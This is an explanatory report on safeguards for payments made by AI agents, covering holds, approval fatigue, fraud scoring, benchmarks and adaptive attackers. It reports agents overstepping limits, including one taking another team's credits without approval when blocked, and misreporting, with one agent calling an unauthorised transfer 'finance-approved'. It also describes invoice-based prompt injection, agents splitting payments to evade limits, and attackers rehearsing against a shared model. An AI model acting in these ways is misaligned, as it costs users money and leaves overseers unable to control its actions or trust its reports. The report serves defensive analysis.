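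|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 4 hours | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 12 hours | 30% | 11% | 38% |
| 24 hours | 60% | 21% | 69% |
| 4 days | 60% | 62% | 85% |

A one-hour hold is almost useless to this firm. RBI's one-hour hold made more sense for a customer who had just made a transfer on their phone and still had it in their hand. Holding a payment for more than 24 hours doesn't help the owner catch more, because they have already looked at it once by then and looking at the same details again is unlikely to help much. After that, only new information from outside improves the odds of catching a bad payment.

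The firm could benefit more from a faster response than from a longer hold. If the owner reads 80% of the bank's phone alerts within an hour, a one-hour hold gives the owner a 48% chance of stopping the fraud. That is nearly as good as a full day's hold with a daily review, and genuine suppliers get their money 23 hours sooner.

The default when nobody responds also matters. Under RBI's abandoned proposal, the bank would have sent the payment after an hour unless the customer cancelled it. Under the new draft, the bank cancels the payment unless the trusted person approves it. With a one-hour hold and an owner who looks once a day, cancelling by default would stop over 98% of fraudulent payments. It would also cancel about 96% of genuine ones, so the owner would soon turn it off. With a 24-hour hold, the owner sees every payment in time, so the genuine ones go out and the only frauds that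 get through are those the owner fails to recognise.

For a first payment to a new account, the firm should usually hold the payment long enough for the owner to respond, and cancel it if they don't. If the owner is ill for a week, a genuine supplier gets paid late, which is annoying but easy to fix. If the firm released payments by default, a fraudulent one would go out while the owner was ill, and the fraudster could keep the money. Automatic release is reasonable for a regular supplier whose account number hasn't changed.

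### When the user approves everything

The table assumes that the owner recognises 60% of frauds, however many payments they check. That's optimistic if the agent asks for approval all day. If one in 500 held payments is fraudulent and the owner checks five a day, they will see a fraud about once every 100 days. By then they may be approving payments without reading the account number.

Axiom Economics gives the same reason for showing fewer warnings. Repeated prompts on routine payments can tire people or make them click out of habit, without thinking. The effect of the loss messages faded in the online experiment, which is consistent with this, though three payments in one session are too few to show what happens over months. False alarms in that experiment did not make people significantly more likely to pay the fraudster, but they cut genuine payments by about three percentage points.

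Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in over 40%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most were presumably fine. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble instead. That is a sensible way to supervise programming, where the user can often undo a bad change. It works less well for instant transfers, because the money has gone by the time the user notices a bad payment.

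Sending the owner fewer requests would help most. If regular suppliers are on an approved list, the owner needs to see only new accounts, changed account numbers and large sums. A person's time costs far more than a ten-cent payment, so small purchases need a limit on total spending rather than individual approval. If the agent still produces 20 requests a day, the firm should narrow what the agent may do or accept that the owner isn't really checking them.

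The content of the request matters too. An owner who sees "Approve £840 to Harlow Print?" is likely to say yes, because they know the supplier and expect the bill. A better request would show the old and new account numbers side by side and identify an emailed invoice as the source of the change. The results of Akesson and colleagues also suggest giving the owner easy alternatives to approval, such as buttons to cancel, wait until tomorrow or call the supplier on the number in the firm's records. The agent shouldn't write the explanation on this screen, because the planted text could influence what it writes.

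A firm can measure how carefully its approvers read payment requests by occasionally adding a harmless fake one with a wrong account number. If they approve three out of four of these fakes, the approval step provides little protection. A company whose agents make thousands of payments a month should probably run this test, though it may seem excessive for a business with two employees.

### Purchases that cannot wait

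Some purchases lose their value if the agent has to wait. An agent that needs a ten-cent piece of data to finish a report can't pause for 12 hours, and an x402 payment may expire within minutes. A cheap flight may be gone by the time the user replies. Holding every payment would make an agent useless for much of what people want it to do.

Holds can also cause mistakes. Firms told the FCA that if a bank holds a transfer that a customer started on a shop's website, the shop may assume the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, and the money may then arrive days later. The company that started the transfer for the customer can't cancel it. A person who saw no confirmation would probably ring the shop or the bank, but an agent might buy the same item elsewhere, and the user would pay twice when the bank released the first transfer. The agent's software therefore needs to treat a held payment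 as a separate state, neither paid nor failed, and the agent should not buy a replacement until the first payment is settled or cancelled.

The agent might also get round the hold by paying another way. If its task is to buy a ticket today and the bank transfer is on hold, it may see a card or a stablecoin wallet as a sensible alternative. That would be right if the hold were a technical fault, but not if the bank suspected the seller. A hold on a payee only works if it covers every payment method the agent has, so it's best to enforce it in the software that stores all the credentials.

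For most urgent purchases, a reversible payment is a better safeguard than a delay. The agent can pay by card, within a low cap, and the user can review the purchase that evening and dispute it if necessary. The UK's power to hold payments doesn't cover card payments that the shop initiates. For a hotel, the agent can choose a refundable rate, which secures the room at once and gives the user time to check the booking. That rate usually costs more, but the extra is probably worth paying for a large or unusual booking.

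Bills are seldom urgent. Many suppliers allow 30 days for payment, but a person may pay on the first day to avoid forgetting. An agent has no such reason to pay early, so it can tell the owner about a changed account number as soon as the invoice arrives and schedule the payment for three days before it is due. That gives the owner almost four weeks to call the supplier, without late fees.

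## Can anomaly scoring tell a bad agent payment from a good one?

A bank can't hold every payment or call every customer, so it has to choose which payments to check. Most banks and card issuers use a risk score to let nearly all payments through, ask for more proof on some and block a few. Scoring helps stop a lot of fraud on payments by people. It will probably do less for payments by agents, because some of the best signals come from a person using a device, and many of the agent payments that would lose the user money look ordinary.

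### How a bank builds a score

The bank first labels past payments as fraudulent or legitimate. Most fraud labels come from customer complaints. It then calculates features for each payment, which are numbers that may help separate the two groups. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) uses a typical set that includes the amount compared with the customer's earlier spending, the hour, the time since the last payment, and the customer's history with that shop.

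A training program then searches for combinations of features that were common in the fraudulent payments and rare in the others. Popular methods build hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is over three times the customer's average, and raises or lowers the score slightly. The bank can use the total to estimate the chance that a new payment is fraudulent. Software can also look for unusual payments without using fraud labels, which helps against new kinds of fraud but also flags honest customers on holiday.

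Finally, the bank sets thresholds. It might allow payments with an estimated fraud risk below 2%, require a step-up check between 2% and 50%, and block the rest. The best threshold depends on the size of the payment. If a review costs £5 in staff time, a 2% risk justifies reviewing an £840 transfer, where the expected loss is £16.80, but not a £20 purchase, where it is 40p.

Reliable fraud labels will be hard to get for agent payments. Few agents have been making payments long enough for many frauds to be identified, and users won't report overpayments they never notice. The bank will then record those overpayments as legitimate, and the next version of its software will treat similar payments as normal.

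### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a bank scores a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its scoring software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the legitimate ones. That produces 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the alarms are correct.

In general, let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds that the software flags, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate payments it flags. The share of alarms that are right is then pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When fraud is rare, the false positive rate matters most. In this example, the bank would have to cut that rate from 1% to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be right. If only one payment in 16,000 were fraudulent, as in Austria, software with the original 1% rate would be right about once in 200 alarms.

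Scoring can look better than this when tested on data with a lot of fraud. Ogunsusi's best classifier flagged 1,429 of 1,501 frauds and 720 of about 260,000 legitimate payments, so about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. But the data were artificial, and fraud was common in them, at one payment in 173. With the same detection and false positive rates, about 26% of alarms would be correct if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, and 2% at the Austrian rate.

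A bank can tolerate many false alarms if each one takes the customer little effort to resolve. In the first example, about one customer in 100 has to tap a phone, and the bank can stop up to 800 frauds. Declining all those payments would be much worse. Online shops seem to inconvenience a larger share of their customers. In a 2026 survey that Visa commissioned, 65% of merchants reported wrongly challenging or declining between 2% and 10% of legitimate customers.

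Step-up checks cost more when an agent pays, because the bank has to interrupt a user who delegated the task to avoid interruptions.

### How much fraud banks stop

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body UK Finance, reports that the industry stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70% of the amount criminals tried to steal. The share was about the same for cards (£1.33 billion stopped, £595 million lost) and remote banking (£240 million stopped, £104 million lost). It was also about 70% in the first half of 2025, when the industry stopped £870 million (UK Finance, 2025), and in the first half of 2026, when it stopped £810.5 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

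These totals cover all the industry's security systems, and UK Finance doesn't say how much of the prevention is due to scoring. They may also overstate how much money banks saved, because a thief who tries one stolen card at five shops could add to the total five times. The fall in UK card fraud losses, from 0.084% of spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025, is more reassuring, though stronger authentication probably explains part of it.

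UK Finance gives no comparable prevention figure for APP fraud. Losses from it rose 19% in 2025 and were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. A manipulated agent's payments can also look ordinary.

### What EU banks gain from low fraud

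EU law lets payment firms with low fraud rates use scores to skip strong authentication on some remote payments. For cards, a firm's fraud rate must be at most 0.13% to exempt payments of up to €100 and at most 0.06% for payments of up to €250, according to the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. The limit is lower still for payments of up to €500.

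The firm calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote card payments in that period, including those it authenticated. A firm with a rate of 0.10% can therefore skip authentication on a €90 purchase but not on a €110 one, even if it has almost no fraud on payments between €100 and €250. With €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days, €130,000 of fraud would bring it to the first ceiling. If badly supervised agents pushed it over that ceiling, its human customers would lose the exemption too, so the firm has a strong reason to watch agents carefully.

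The firm must also check each payment in real time. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* rules out the exemption if the firm finds abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer, or unusual information about the payer's device or software. A new agent could easily trigger both conditions by paying from a distant server at 3 am. If the issuer gets used to payments from that server, the user no longer has to authenticate each one, but the server's address then does little to distinguish the user's agent from a thief's software running at the same cloud provider.

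New EU rules may eventually set out how banks should handle payments made through agents. The Council adopted the Payment Services Regulation on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the regulation strengthens transaction monitoring, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers, and will apply 21 months after it enters into force, no earlier than the second half of 2028. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect detailed standards on monitoring 12 months after entry into force. Those standards would be a sensible place to explain what counts as unusual software when the user has chosen to pay through an agent.

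### Signals that agents remove and add

Banks look at how customers use their accounts as well as what they pay for. A thief may paste an account number that the owner would type, or log in from a strange device and go straight to the payment page. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say such signals can reveal an intruder even if the credentials are valid. An agent connected directly to the bank doesn't type or browse. An agent that clicks through the bank's website does leave a pattern, but that pattern may not change when someone manipulates the agent.

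Agent payments can also come with evidence that banks don't get when a person pays. The user may have signed a mandate, which the bank can compare with the payment. The software that runs the agent can keep a tool log, a record of the pages and files the agent opened and the programs it called. In the invoice case, the log could show that the new account number came from an emailed PDF and matched nothing in the firm's records. The bank would learn much more from that than from the amount or the time of day.

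*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends learning what is normal for each deployment, including which tools the agent uses, how often, with what inputs and at what cost. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) uses decision trees, as banks do, to score the risk of an agent's activity before the agent does anything sensitive. The software has to keep records across sessions to notice gradual changes, and according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current systems for running agents don't do this.

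Many agents also write down a reason for each action, but this is weaker evidence than the log because the model that writes the reason has read the planted text. An honest agent or a manipulated one could write "Paying Harlow Print's invoice to its updated account." The log is more reliable if separate software writes it and the agent can't edit it.

The bank usually can't see the agent's log. The agent's provider has the log, the shop has the order, and the bank has the payment history. The provider could send the bank a single fact, such as that the account number came from an email attachment, without sharing the user's correspondence.

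### Agentic Commerce Bench

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) is the most detailed test of scoring on agent payments. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, an agent payments firm, and released both the test and their detection software, which combines fixed rules with statistical checks on each agent's spending.

The test uses artificial sessions, each a sequence of actions by one agent paying over x402. Srivastava and Paul based the prices and failure rates on 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 real settlements. Every agent has its own limit, between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a five-cent payment can be normal for one agent and excessive for another. About 15% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the seller first quoted.

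Some sessions contain one of 20 kinds of fraud or misuse, six of which involve a genuine seller taking more than it should. Srivastava and Paul set their thresholds using only clean sessions, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. They set the main threshold on the combined score because seven separate detectors, each allowed to flag 10%, would together have sent 47% of sessions for review. On new traffic, the software flagged 6.5% of clean sessions and blocked 0.9%.

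| What happens in the session | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity differs from the authenticated one | 1.00 |
| Seller exploits retries to get paid again | 1.00 |
| Someone reuses an old payment label | 0.96 |
| Payment exceeds the agent's limit | 0.90 |
| Payments creep upwards | 0.89 |
| Agent plans to evade a control | 0.72 |
| Agent's stated intention differs from its action | 0.59 |
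| Structuring | 0.53 |
| Seller adds charges step by step | 0.43 |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | 0.38 |
| Someone plants instructions in a tool's description | 0.35 |
| Too many payments in a short time | 0.11 |
| **Clean session, for comparison** | **0.065** |
| Substituted payee, price discrimination or disguised service | 0.06 |
| Seller charges full price for a cheaper service | 0.04 |
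| Overcharging, or purchase outside the agent's field | 0.03 |
| Invented fee, or payments spread over changing payees | 0.00 |

In eight of the classes, the software did no better than chance, flagging bad sessions no more often than honest ones. One of these classes, the cheaper service at full price, is an experimental control. None of the modelled evidence can reveal it, so a high score there would have suggested a flaw in the test.

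Most classes had only about 30 sessions, so small differences mean little. The margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true rate for structuring could be anywhere from about 34% to 72%. The 0.11 for too many payments is four sessions out of 37, and chance alone would produce two or three, so that class may well belong with the other eight.

### Where a simple rule works better

The most successful checks in the benchmark mostly enforce a rule or measure a departure from the agent's own spending. The identity check, for example, got a perfect result by comparing two names. For payments over the limit, a hard cap in the wallet would work better than a score, because it would stop all of them, while the software missed about one in ten. A velocity limit would also work better for too many payments in a short time, because it bounds the loss even if a score can't distinguish a suspicious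 burst from a busy afternoon.

To the bank, the invoice case looks most like payee substitution, and the software flagged two of 35 payee substitution sessions. From inside the agent, it looks more like obeying a planted instruction, which the software detected 38% of the time. Neither rate is good enough to rely on. An approved payee list would stop the payment whatever its anomaly score.

Overcharging is hard to detect for a different reason. The dishonest sellers in the test charged 15% to 70% above their quotes, but some honest prices rose by similar amounts. The supplier that bills £940 for £600 of work falls within that range, since it charges 57% too much. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of the overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

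Software could catch many of these cases if it had a reliable figure to compare with the bill. Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to become easier to check on systems where the seller commits to a quote before payment. AP2 does this by having the seller sign the order, which makes any difference between the signed price and the final charge easy to find. The seller's past prices would also help, though a patient seller can raise prices slowly enough to make the higher price look normal.

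### Reading the agent's reasoning

Srivastava and Paul also compared four ways to spot trouble in an agent's written reasoning. A list of suspicious keywords caught nothing. Garak, a widely used security scanner from Nvidia, also caught nothing when they ran its tests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The scanner was working properly, because it gave the maximum score to a standard jailbreak phrase. But it gave zero to "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit", which plainly describes payment evasion.

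A language model judging the reasoning gave that sentence a score of 0.95. The model caught an average of 26% of cases across the four relevant classes, but it also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. Patterns that Srivastava and Paul wrote for payment evasion caught 20% and flagged no legitimate reasoning in the comparison. The patterns are probably the better choice for routine use. However, the reasoning texts included only 51 different strings, and an agent trying to evade a limit might not write down its plan so plainly.

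A check that reads only the agent's reasoning also can't detect a payment that contradicts it. If the agent writes that it is paying $5 and then sends $50, someone has to compare the two records, which doesn't require judging whether the agent sounds honest.

### Accidental duplicates

Duplicate payments are one of the few problems the software detects almost every time. In the test traffic, 20.3% of settlements fail, and the agents retry 70% of those failures. In 65% of the retries, the agent uses a new payment label, so the user pays twice. That is about nine double payments per 100 orders with no criminal involved, although the rate will vary greatly between systems.

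The software flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an accident led to a double payment, and all 28 in which a dishonest seller exploited retries. It can't distinguish between the two, but it doesn't need to before the second payment goes out, because the user wants that payment stopped either way.

The check depends on a request fingerprint, a label that stays with one intended purchase. Without it, paying twice for one data sheet can look identical to buying two sheets. The payment system uses a separate label, the idempotency key, to recognise a retry. If the agent's software creates a new key for a retry by mistake, the fingerprint still shows that both payments were for the same purchase. For a business bill, the invoice number could serve as the fingerprint.

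### When a review costs more than the payment

The median payment in Gordon AI's traffic was $0.007. If a person spends $1 worth of time reviewing it, the review costs 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul calculate that, at this price, running their software on the test traffic costs 7.2 times the value of the payments it protects. Even with reviews at ten cents each, the cost is 1.3 times that value. Larger payments change the result:

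| Median payment | Total cost as a multiple of payment value |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul therefore put the break-even point near $0.05. That is probably far too optimistic for ordinary traffic. It compares the cost of reviews with the value of all payments, rather than with the fraud the reviews prevent. More than a fifth of the test sessions were also attacks, far more than on a normal account. The totals also seem to leave out the cost of reviewing actual attacks, because they rise by about $118 for each extra dollar per review, which matches the number of clean sessions flagged.

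Suppose instead that one session in 1,000 is bad. At the 10% review setting, the software caught 44% of attacks overall and flagged 6.5% of clean sessions. A reviewer would look at about 149 sessions for each attack found. At $1 per review, reviewing is worthwhile only if the average attack would have cost the user more than $149. That makes sense for a firm that pays £840 invoices, but not for an agent that buys data at ten cents a time.

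Loosening or tightening the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Srivastava and Paul allowed reviews of only 1% of clean sessions, detection fell to 26%. Allowing 20% raised detection to 69%, but would give reviewers about three times as many false alarms as the original threshold.

One suggestion for tiny payments is to review the agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of judging each payment. An agent making 2,000 payments a day at $0.007 each spends about $98 a week, so a weekly $1 review adds about 1% to the cost. The reviewer can look for new patterns, such as a seller whose prices have doubled, while a spending cap limits the loss between reviews.

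### How far to trust the benchmark

These figures support only limited conclusions. The sessions are artificial, and the real settlements that Srivastava and Paul used came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. The $0.007 median may mostly describe that one customer's agent. Srivastava and Paul also designed both the attacks and the detectors, which can make detection look easier than it is. Their safeguards included making honest and dishonest prices overlap, and they reported many failures of their own software.

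It is also hard to tell from these results how well scoring would work for a bank with years of data on millions of shops. The software scored the agent's reasoning and payment details but didn't use each seller's detailed history, which Srivastava and Paul think is the largest untapped source of evidence. A card network could notice that a seller charges agents more than it charges people, even if each price looks reasonable.

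### What other studies find

Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, reports better results on a different simulation. It assigned 1,422 simulated agents to a standard set of artificial card payments and added attacks such as stolen identities and purchases outside an agent's permission. The system caught every purchase outside the agent's permission and over 99% of attempts to impersonate an agent. It caught only 72% of payments by compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that someone has taken over or manipulated, and automatically approved 27% of them.

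The perfect results again come from explicit rules. If an agent may only buy office supplies, software can reject a hotel booking without estimating the chance of fraud. Compromised agents are a better test of scoring, and they were the hardest case. None of the five attack types involved a genuine seller that overcharges, the case that Srivastava and Paul's software handled badly.

Across all payments in Ogunsusi's test, the system flagged 65% of frauds and 1.03% of legitimate payments for review or rejection. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged payments would be fraud, almost the same as in the first example. The system did better on large sums, flagging 83% of fraud by value.

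The study also tested which information helped most, using the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are right. Adding the customer's payment history raised the score from 52% to 67%, and adding information about the agent raised it only to 69%. Information about agents may still be useful, because Ogunsusi had to invent it and didn't include tool logs. The results suggest that a bank should keep using ordinary payment history when agents start making payments.

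*SR-Fraud* (2026) also shows how useful history can be. It compares a fraud detector built on a language model with CatBoost, a common decision-tree method. Across all 16,140 cases, the language model caught 11.7 percentage points more of the fraud by value. Where at least three earlier events were on record, the difference was 43.5 points, probably because the language model could compare the new payment with each earlier one, while CatBoost received summaries such as running totals.

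A simpler language-model detector in the same test scored 7.6 points below CatBoost across all cases, but 33.1 points above it in cases with at least three earlier events. A bank could therefore use the language model for established accounts and the cheaper CatBoost for new ones. But neither has any past behaviour to analyse when an agent makes its first payment.

### An agent's first weeks

Until an agent has its own payment history, the bank could compare its payments with the user's, but the user may have delegated exactly the purchases they never made themselves. The bank could also use the history of other agents from the same provider. This works better if those agents do similar jobs, since the history of an agent that pays monthly bills is little help in judging one that buys data every few seconds.

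A mandate lets the bank check payments from the first one. If the user says the agent will pay 40 named suppliers once a month, a second payment to the same supplier that month is suspicious, even on the first day. The user can also start with a low spending cap and raise it after checking several weeks of payments. Without those checks, the software would learn any early mistakes as normal behaviour.

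Besides paying or blocking, a firm can respond to an alarm by restricting the agent. *SoK* recommends, for instance, letting a suspicious agent prepare actions but not carry them out, and cancelling its short-lived credentials. A bookkeeping agent could keep matching invoices and drafting payments while the owner checks what caused the alarm. If the alarm was false, the firm has lost little time because the drafts are ready to send.

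## What do adaptive attackers and machine speed do to these controls?

The tests of anomaly scoring used fixed sets of attacks, but a real thief sees which payments go through and adjusts the next one. Software makes this learning easy. It also lets an agent lose a lot of money before anyone notices. Controls that rely on the thief not knowing a rule, or on a person reacting in time, weaken the most. A cap on total spending weakens the least because it relies on neither.

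### How card thieves learn from refusals

Card testing is the clearest example of thieves learning from a bank's answers. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes how thieves use software to try combinations of card numbers, expiry dates and security codes in online purchases. Each refusal rules out a combination, until an approval confirms that a card works. Visa (2025) puts fraud on tested cards at 22 times the normal rate. A third of the tested cards that thieves went on to use had their first fraud within five days of the approved test.

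A velocity limit at a shop should catch this, since few honest customers try 500 card numbers in a minute. Thieves responded by spreading their tests over many shops around the world. According to Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025), each shop then sees too few attempts to trigger its limit. The limit still forces thieves to use more shops and go more slowly at each one, but it doesn't cap the total number of attempts, because each shop can count only its own.

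Some thieves also wait after testing a card. Visa analysed card data from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to tests at least a year earlier. This differs from the five-day figure probably because some thieves use a card at once while others build up a stock to sell. A bank that watches a tested card closely for only a month will miss the second group.

Attackers don't need to test for a limit that is public. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals have long split their cash into deposits just below that, which is called structuring. Banks therefore add up a customer's deposits over the day, and US law makes it an offence to split deposits to avoid the report. Adding up payments also catches an agent that splits a bill to stay under a payment limit.

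Patient attackers can also change their behavior gradually to get past controls that learn what is normal. A seller that raises its price by 2% a month charges 61% more after two years, though no single increase looks unusual. A firm can catch this by comparing each bill with the price in the original contract as well as with last month's bill.

When a control works well, some of the fraud shifts to other methods. RBI considers account takeover in India negligible now that payments need two proofs of identity, and most fraud there consists of tricking people into paying. In Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses linked to card testing were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, while scams had become the fastest-growing kind of consumer fraud. Visa identified nearly $1 billion of scam activity in those six months and more than $1.4 billion in the next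 six, although the increase may only reflect better detection.

The original control still helps after such a shift, because a criminal who has to talk someone into a payment works much harder than one who types in a stolen card number. But a bank that measures only the fraud on its own cards will overestimate how much its controls have helped its customers.

| Control | What it misses | What covers part of the gap |
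|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Many payments below the cap | A cap on the total |
| Velocity limit at one shop | Attempts spread over many shops | Counting across the card network |
| Extra checks on new payees | A payee that first builds up a clean record | Limits that rise only after the user confirms delivery |
| Anomaly score | Bad payments that resemble normal ones | Comparing the bill with the order and contract |
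| List of reported accounts | An account nobody has reported yet | Limits on first payments |
| Hold on bank transfers | The same purchase by card or stablecoin | One limit and one hold for all payment methods |

The last row matters more for agents than for most people, because an attacker who can influence an agent with several ways to pay will want it to use the one with the fewest checks and no refunds. A firm whose agent only pays bills probably has no reason to give it a stablecoin wallet.

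### When software does the probing

Visa (2026) reported in November that AI has not created new categories of fraud but lets criminals commit existing ones faster and at larger scale. Criminals now use agents to look for weaknesses and test payment controls. *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), an article in Ghana's The New Statesman, reports that these systems can also change tactics as defences respond. A Visa executive told American Banker that attackers need far less technical skill than before (*Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud*, 2026). Visa sells protection against these attacks and does not say how many are automated, but the claims are plausible because the work is repetitive and the bank's responses are easy for software to read.

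*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can learn to evade a fraud detector by seeing only which payments it accepts. In the experiment, a program submitted simulated card payments and adjusted each new one based on earlier results. One of the detectors combined many decision trees, like the ones banks use. When the program controlled everything that detector looked at, 15% of its first 300 attempts succeeded, and 75% of its first 4,000. When the detector also used the card's and the shop's payment history, which the program could neither see nor change, the success rate stayed between 24% and 28% no matter how many attempts it made.

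Hiding the history therefore protected that detector against a program that learns, but it did not protect every detector. Against a neural network, the program succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts even with the history hidden. It also did better against decision trees on a set of real card payments, but that data had no meaningful labels, so the researchers had to choose at random which information to hide.

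Unlike a thief, the program could make thousands of attempts against a detector that never changed in response. A real bank may block the card after a refusal, and a thief has a limited supply of cards. Lunghi and colleagues don't consider the program an immediate threat to any real system.

A bank can limit the number of attempts, which matters a lot. Most velocity limits count completed payments, but for an agent they should count refused ones too. At five a second, 4,000 attempts take about 13 minutes, but they would take about eight weeks if the bank allowed only three an hour from one credential. If an agent gets three refusals in an hour, its user should look into it anyway, whether the cause is an attack or an expired card.

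Automation also reduces the effort of building up a good record before committing fraud. A person might spend six months running a fake shop honestly to build one such record, while software can keep a hundred of these shops going at once, with small genuine sales at each. Srivastava and Paul note that this kind of warm-up fraud is old in card payments, but that doing it at machine speed is new. The best defence is probably to make each good record harder to build, for instance by counting only sales to established customers.

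### Persuading one widely used model

If a criminal sends the same doctored invoice to 1,000 bookkeepers, some will pay, some will phone the supplier, and one may report the account before the others have opened their email. If the same model pays the bills at all 1,000 firms, an invoice that deceives it at one firm may deceive it at all of them.

Suppose a criminal sends a doctored invoice to 1,000 firms, each using an agent with a daily cap of €200, and a typical doctored invoice has a 1% chance of deceiving the model. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about ten firms pay, and the criminal gets up to about €2,000. If the model reacts to an invoice the same way every time, one invoice in 100 deceives every firm's agent, for up to €200,000, and the rest fail. The average loss per invoice is at most €2,000 in both cases. But a criminal who can use the same agent can test invoices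 in private, where no bank or victim sees the failures, and send only one that works.

Real agents fall between these two cases, because firms give them different instructions and records, and a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Sharing one model can also help the defence, because its provider may notice similar hidden text in many customers' invoices, and one correction can protect them all.

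Tests of prompt injection defences need attackers who know how the defence works and can keep revising their attempts, because a defence that resists a fixed set of old attacks may still fail against a new one.

Attackers can't rehearse against an approved payee list they haven't seen. The list differs from firm to firm, and a criminal with a copy of the model still doesn't know which account numbers are on it. Even a criminal who learns the list can't get paid unless they control one of the accounts. The list is therefore a better defence against rehearsed attacks than a second widely available model, which the criminal could also buy and test.

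### When a blocked agent looks for another route

An agent can also bypass a control without any attacker, because the control gets in the way of its goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. The agents took the prohibited shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved route was open, and in 37 of 210, or about 18%, when it was blocked. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

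In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running although its budget was nearly gone. When the approved route was blocked, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team without the finance department's approval and wrote that finance would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

A review of the records supported 83 cases of rule-breaking. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. It therefore makes sense to watch an agent more closely after refusing it a payment. Firms should also check the payment record itself, because some agents misdescribed what they had done. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

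In a follow-up with two Gemini models, agents whose approved route was blocked took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an official way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. These are small samples from the two models that broke the rules most often, but a reporting option takes little work to add. A payment agent could have a "can't pay, needs the owner" status that counts as a proper end to the task.

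A hard limit holds whether or not the agent accepts it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a support agent that received a request for a $1,200 refund but could issue at most $500. It should have refunded nothing and passed the request to someone senior. In 60 trials, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine the agent issued a smaller refund that the customer hadn't agreed to. When the refund tool had no limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. The limit applied to each refund, so a firm would also need a limit on total refunds.

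It is difficult to decide how much to tell an agent about a refusal. The software framework *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic error, because an agent that sees the reason can rephrase its request or try another tool. But an honest agent that doesn't know why a payment failed may assume a technical fault and also try another tool. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent that the refusal is final and that it must not pay another way, and to send the detailed reason to the user's phone.

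### How much an agent loses before someone stops it

The loss before a stop is r × v × T, where r is the number of payments per second, v is their average value, and T is the number of seconds until someone has both noticed the problem and stopped the payments.

Suppose a tricked person makes one €100 payment every two minutes. In half an hour, they lose €1,500. An agent making five €1 payments a second loses €9,000 in the same time, although each payment is a hundredth of the size. To keep the agent's loss to €1,500, someone would have to notice and stop it within five minutes.

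| Time until the payments stop | Person's loss | Agent's loss | Either one's loss with a €200 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about €250 | €1,500 | €200 |
| 30 minutes | €1,500 | €9,000 | €200 |
| 8 hours | €24,000 | €144,000 | €200 |

The cap halts the agent after 40 seconds. If the agent paid ten times as fast, the cap would halt it after four seconds, and the loss would still be €200, because the bank checks the cap before it releases each payment. Payments continue after an alert, so the loss grows with every second of delay. If the bank sends the alert when the agent has used 80% of its cap, the user has eight seconds to respond at the original speed.

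Human review can also stay effective at any speed if each payment waits for approval, but then the reviewer limits how fast the agent works. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each payment can check 960 in an eight-hour day. The agent would make 144,000 in that time. The firm would have to hire 150 reviewers or let people approve payments in bulk without really checking each one.

Reviewing the accounts afterwards is still useful against slow losses, such as a thief who knows the cap and takes €199 a day.

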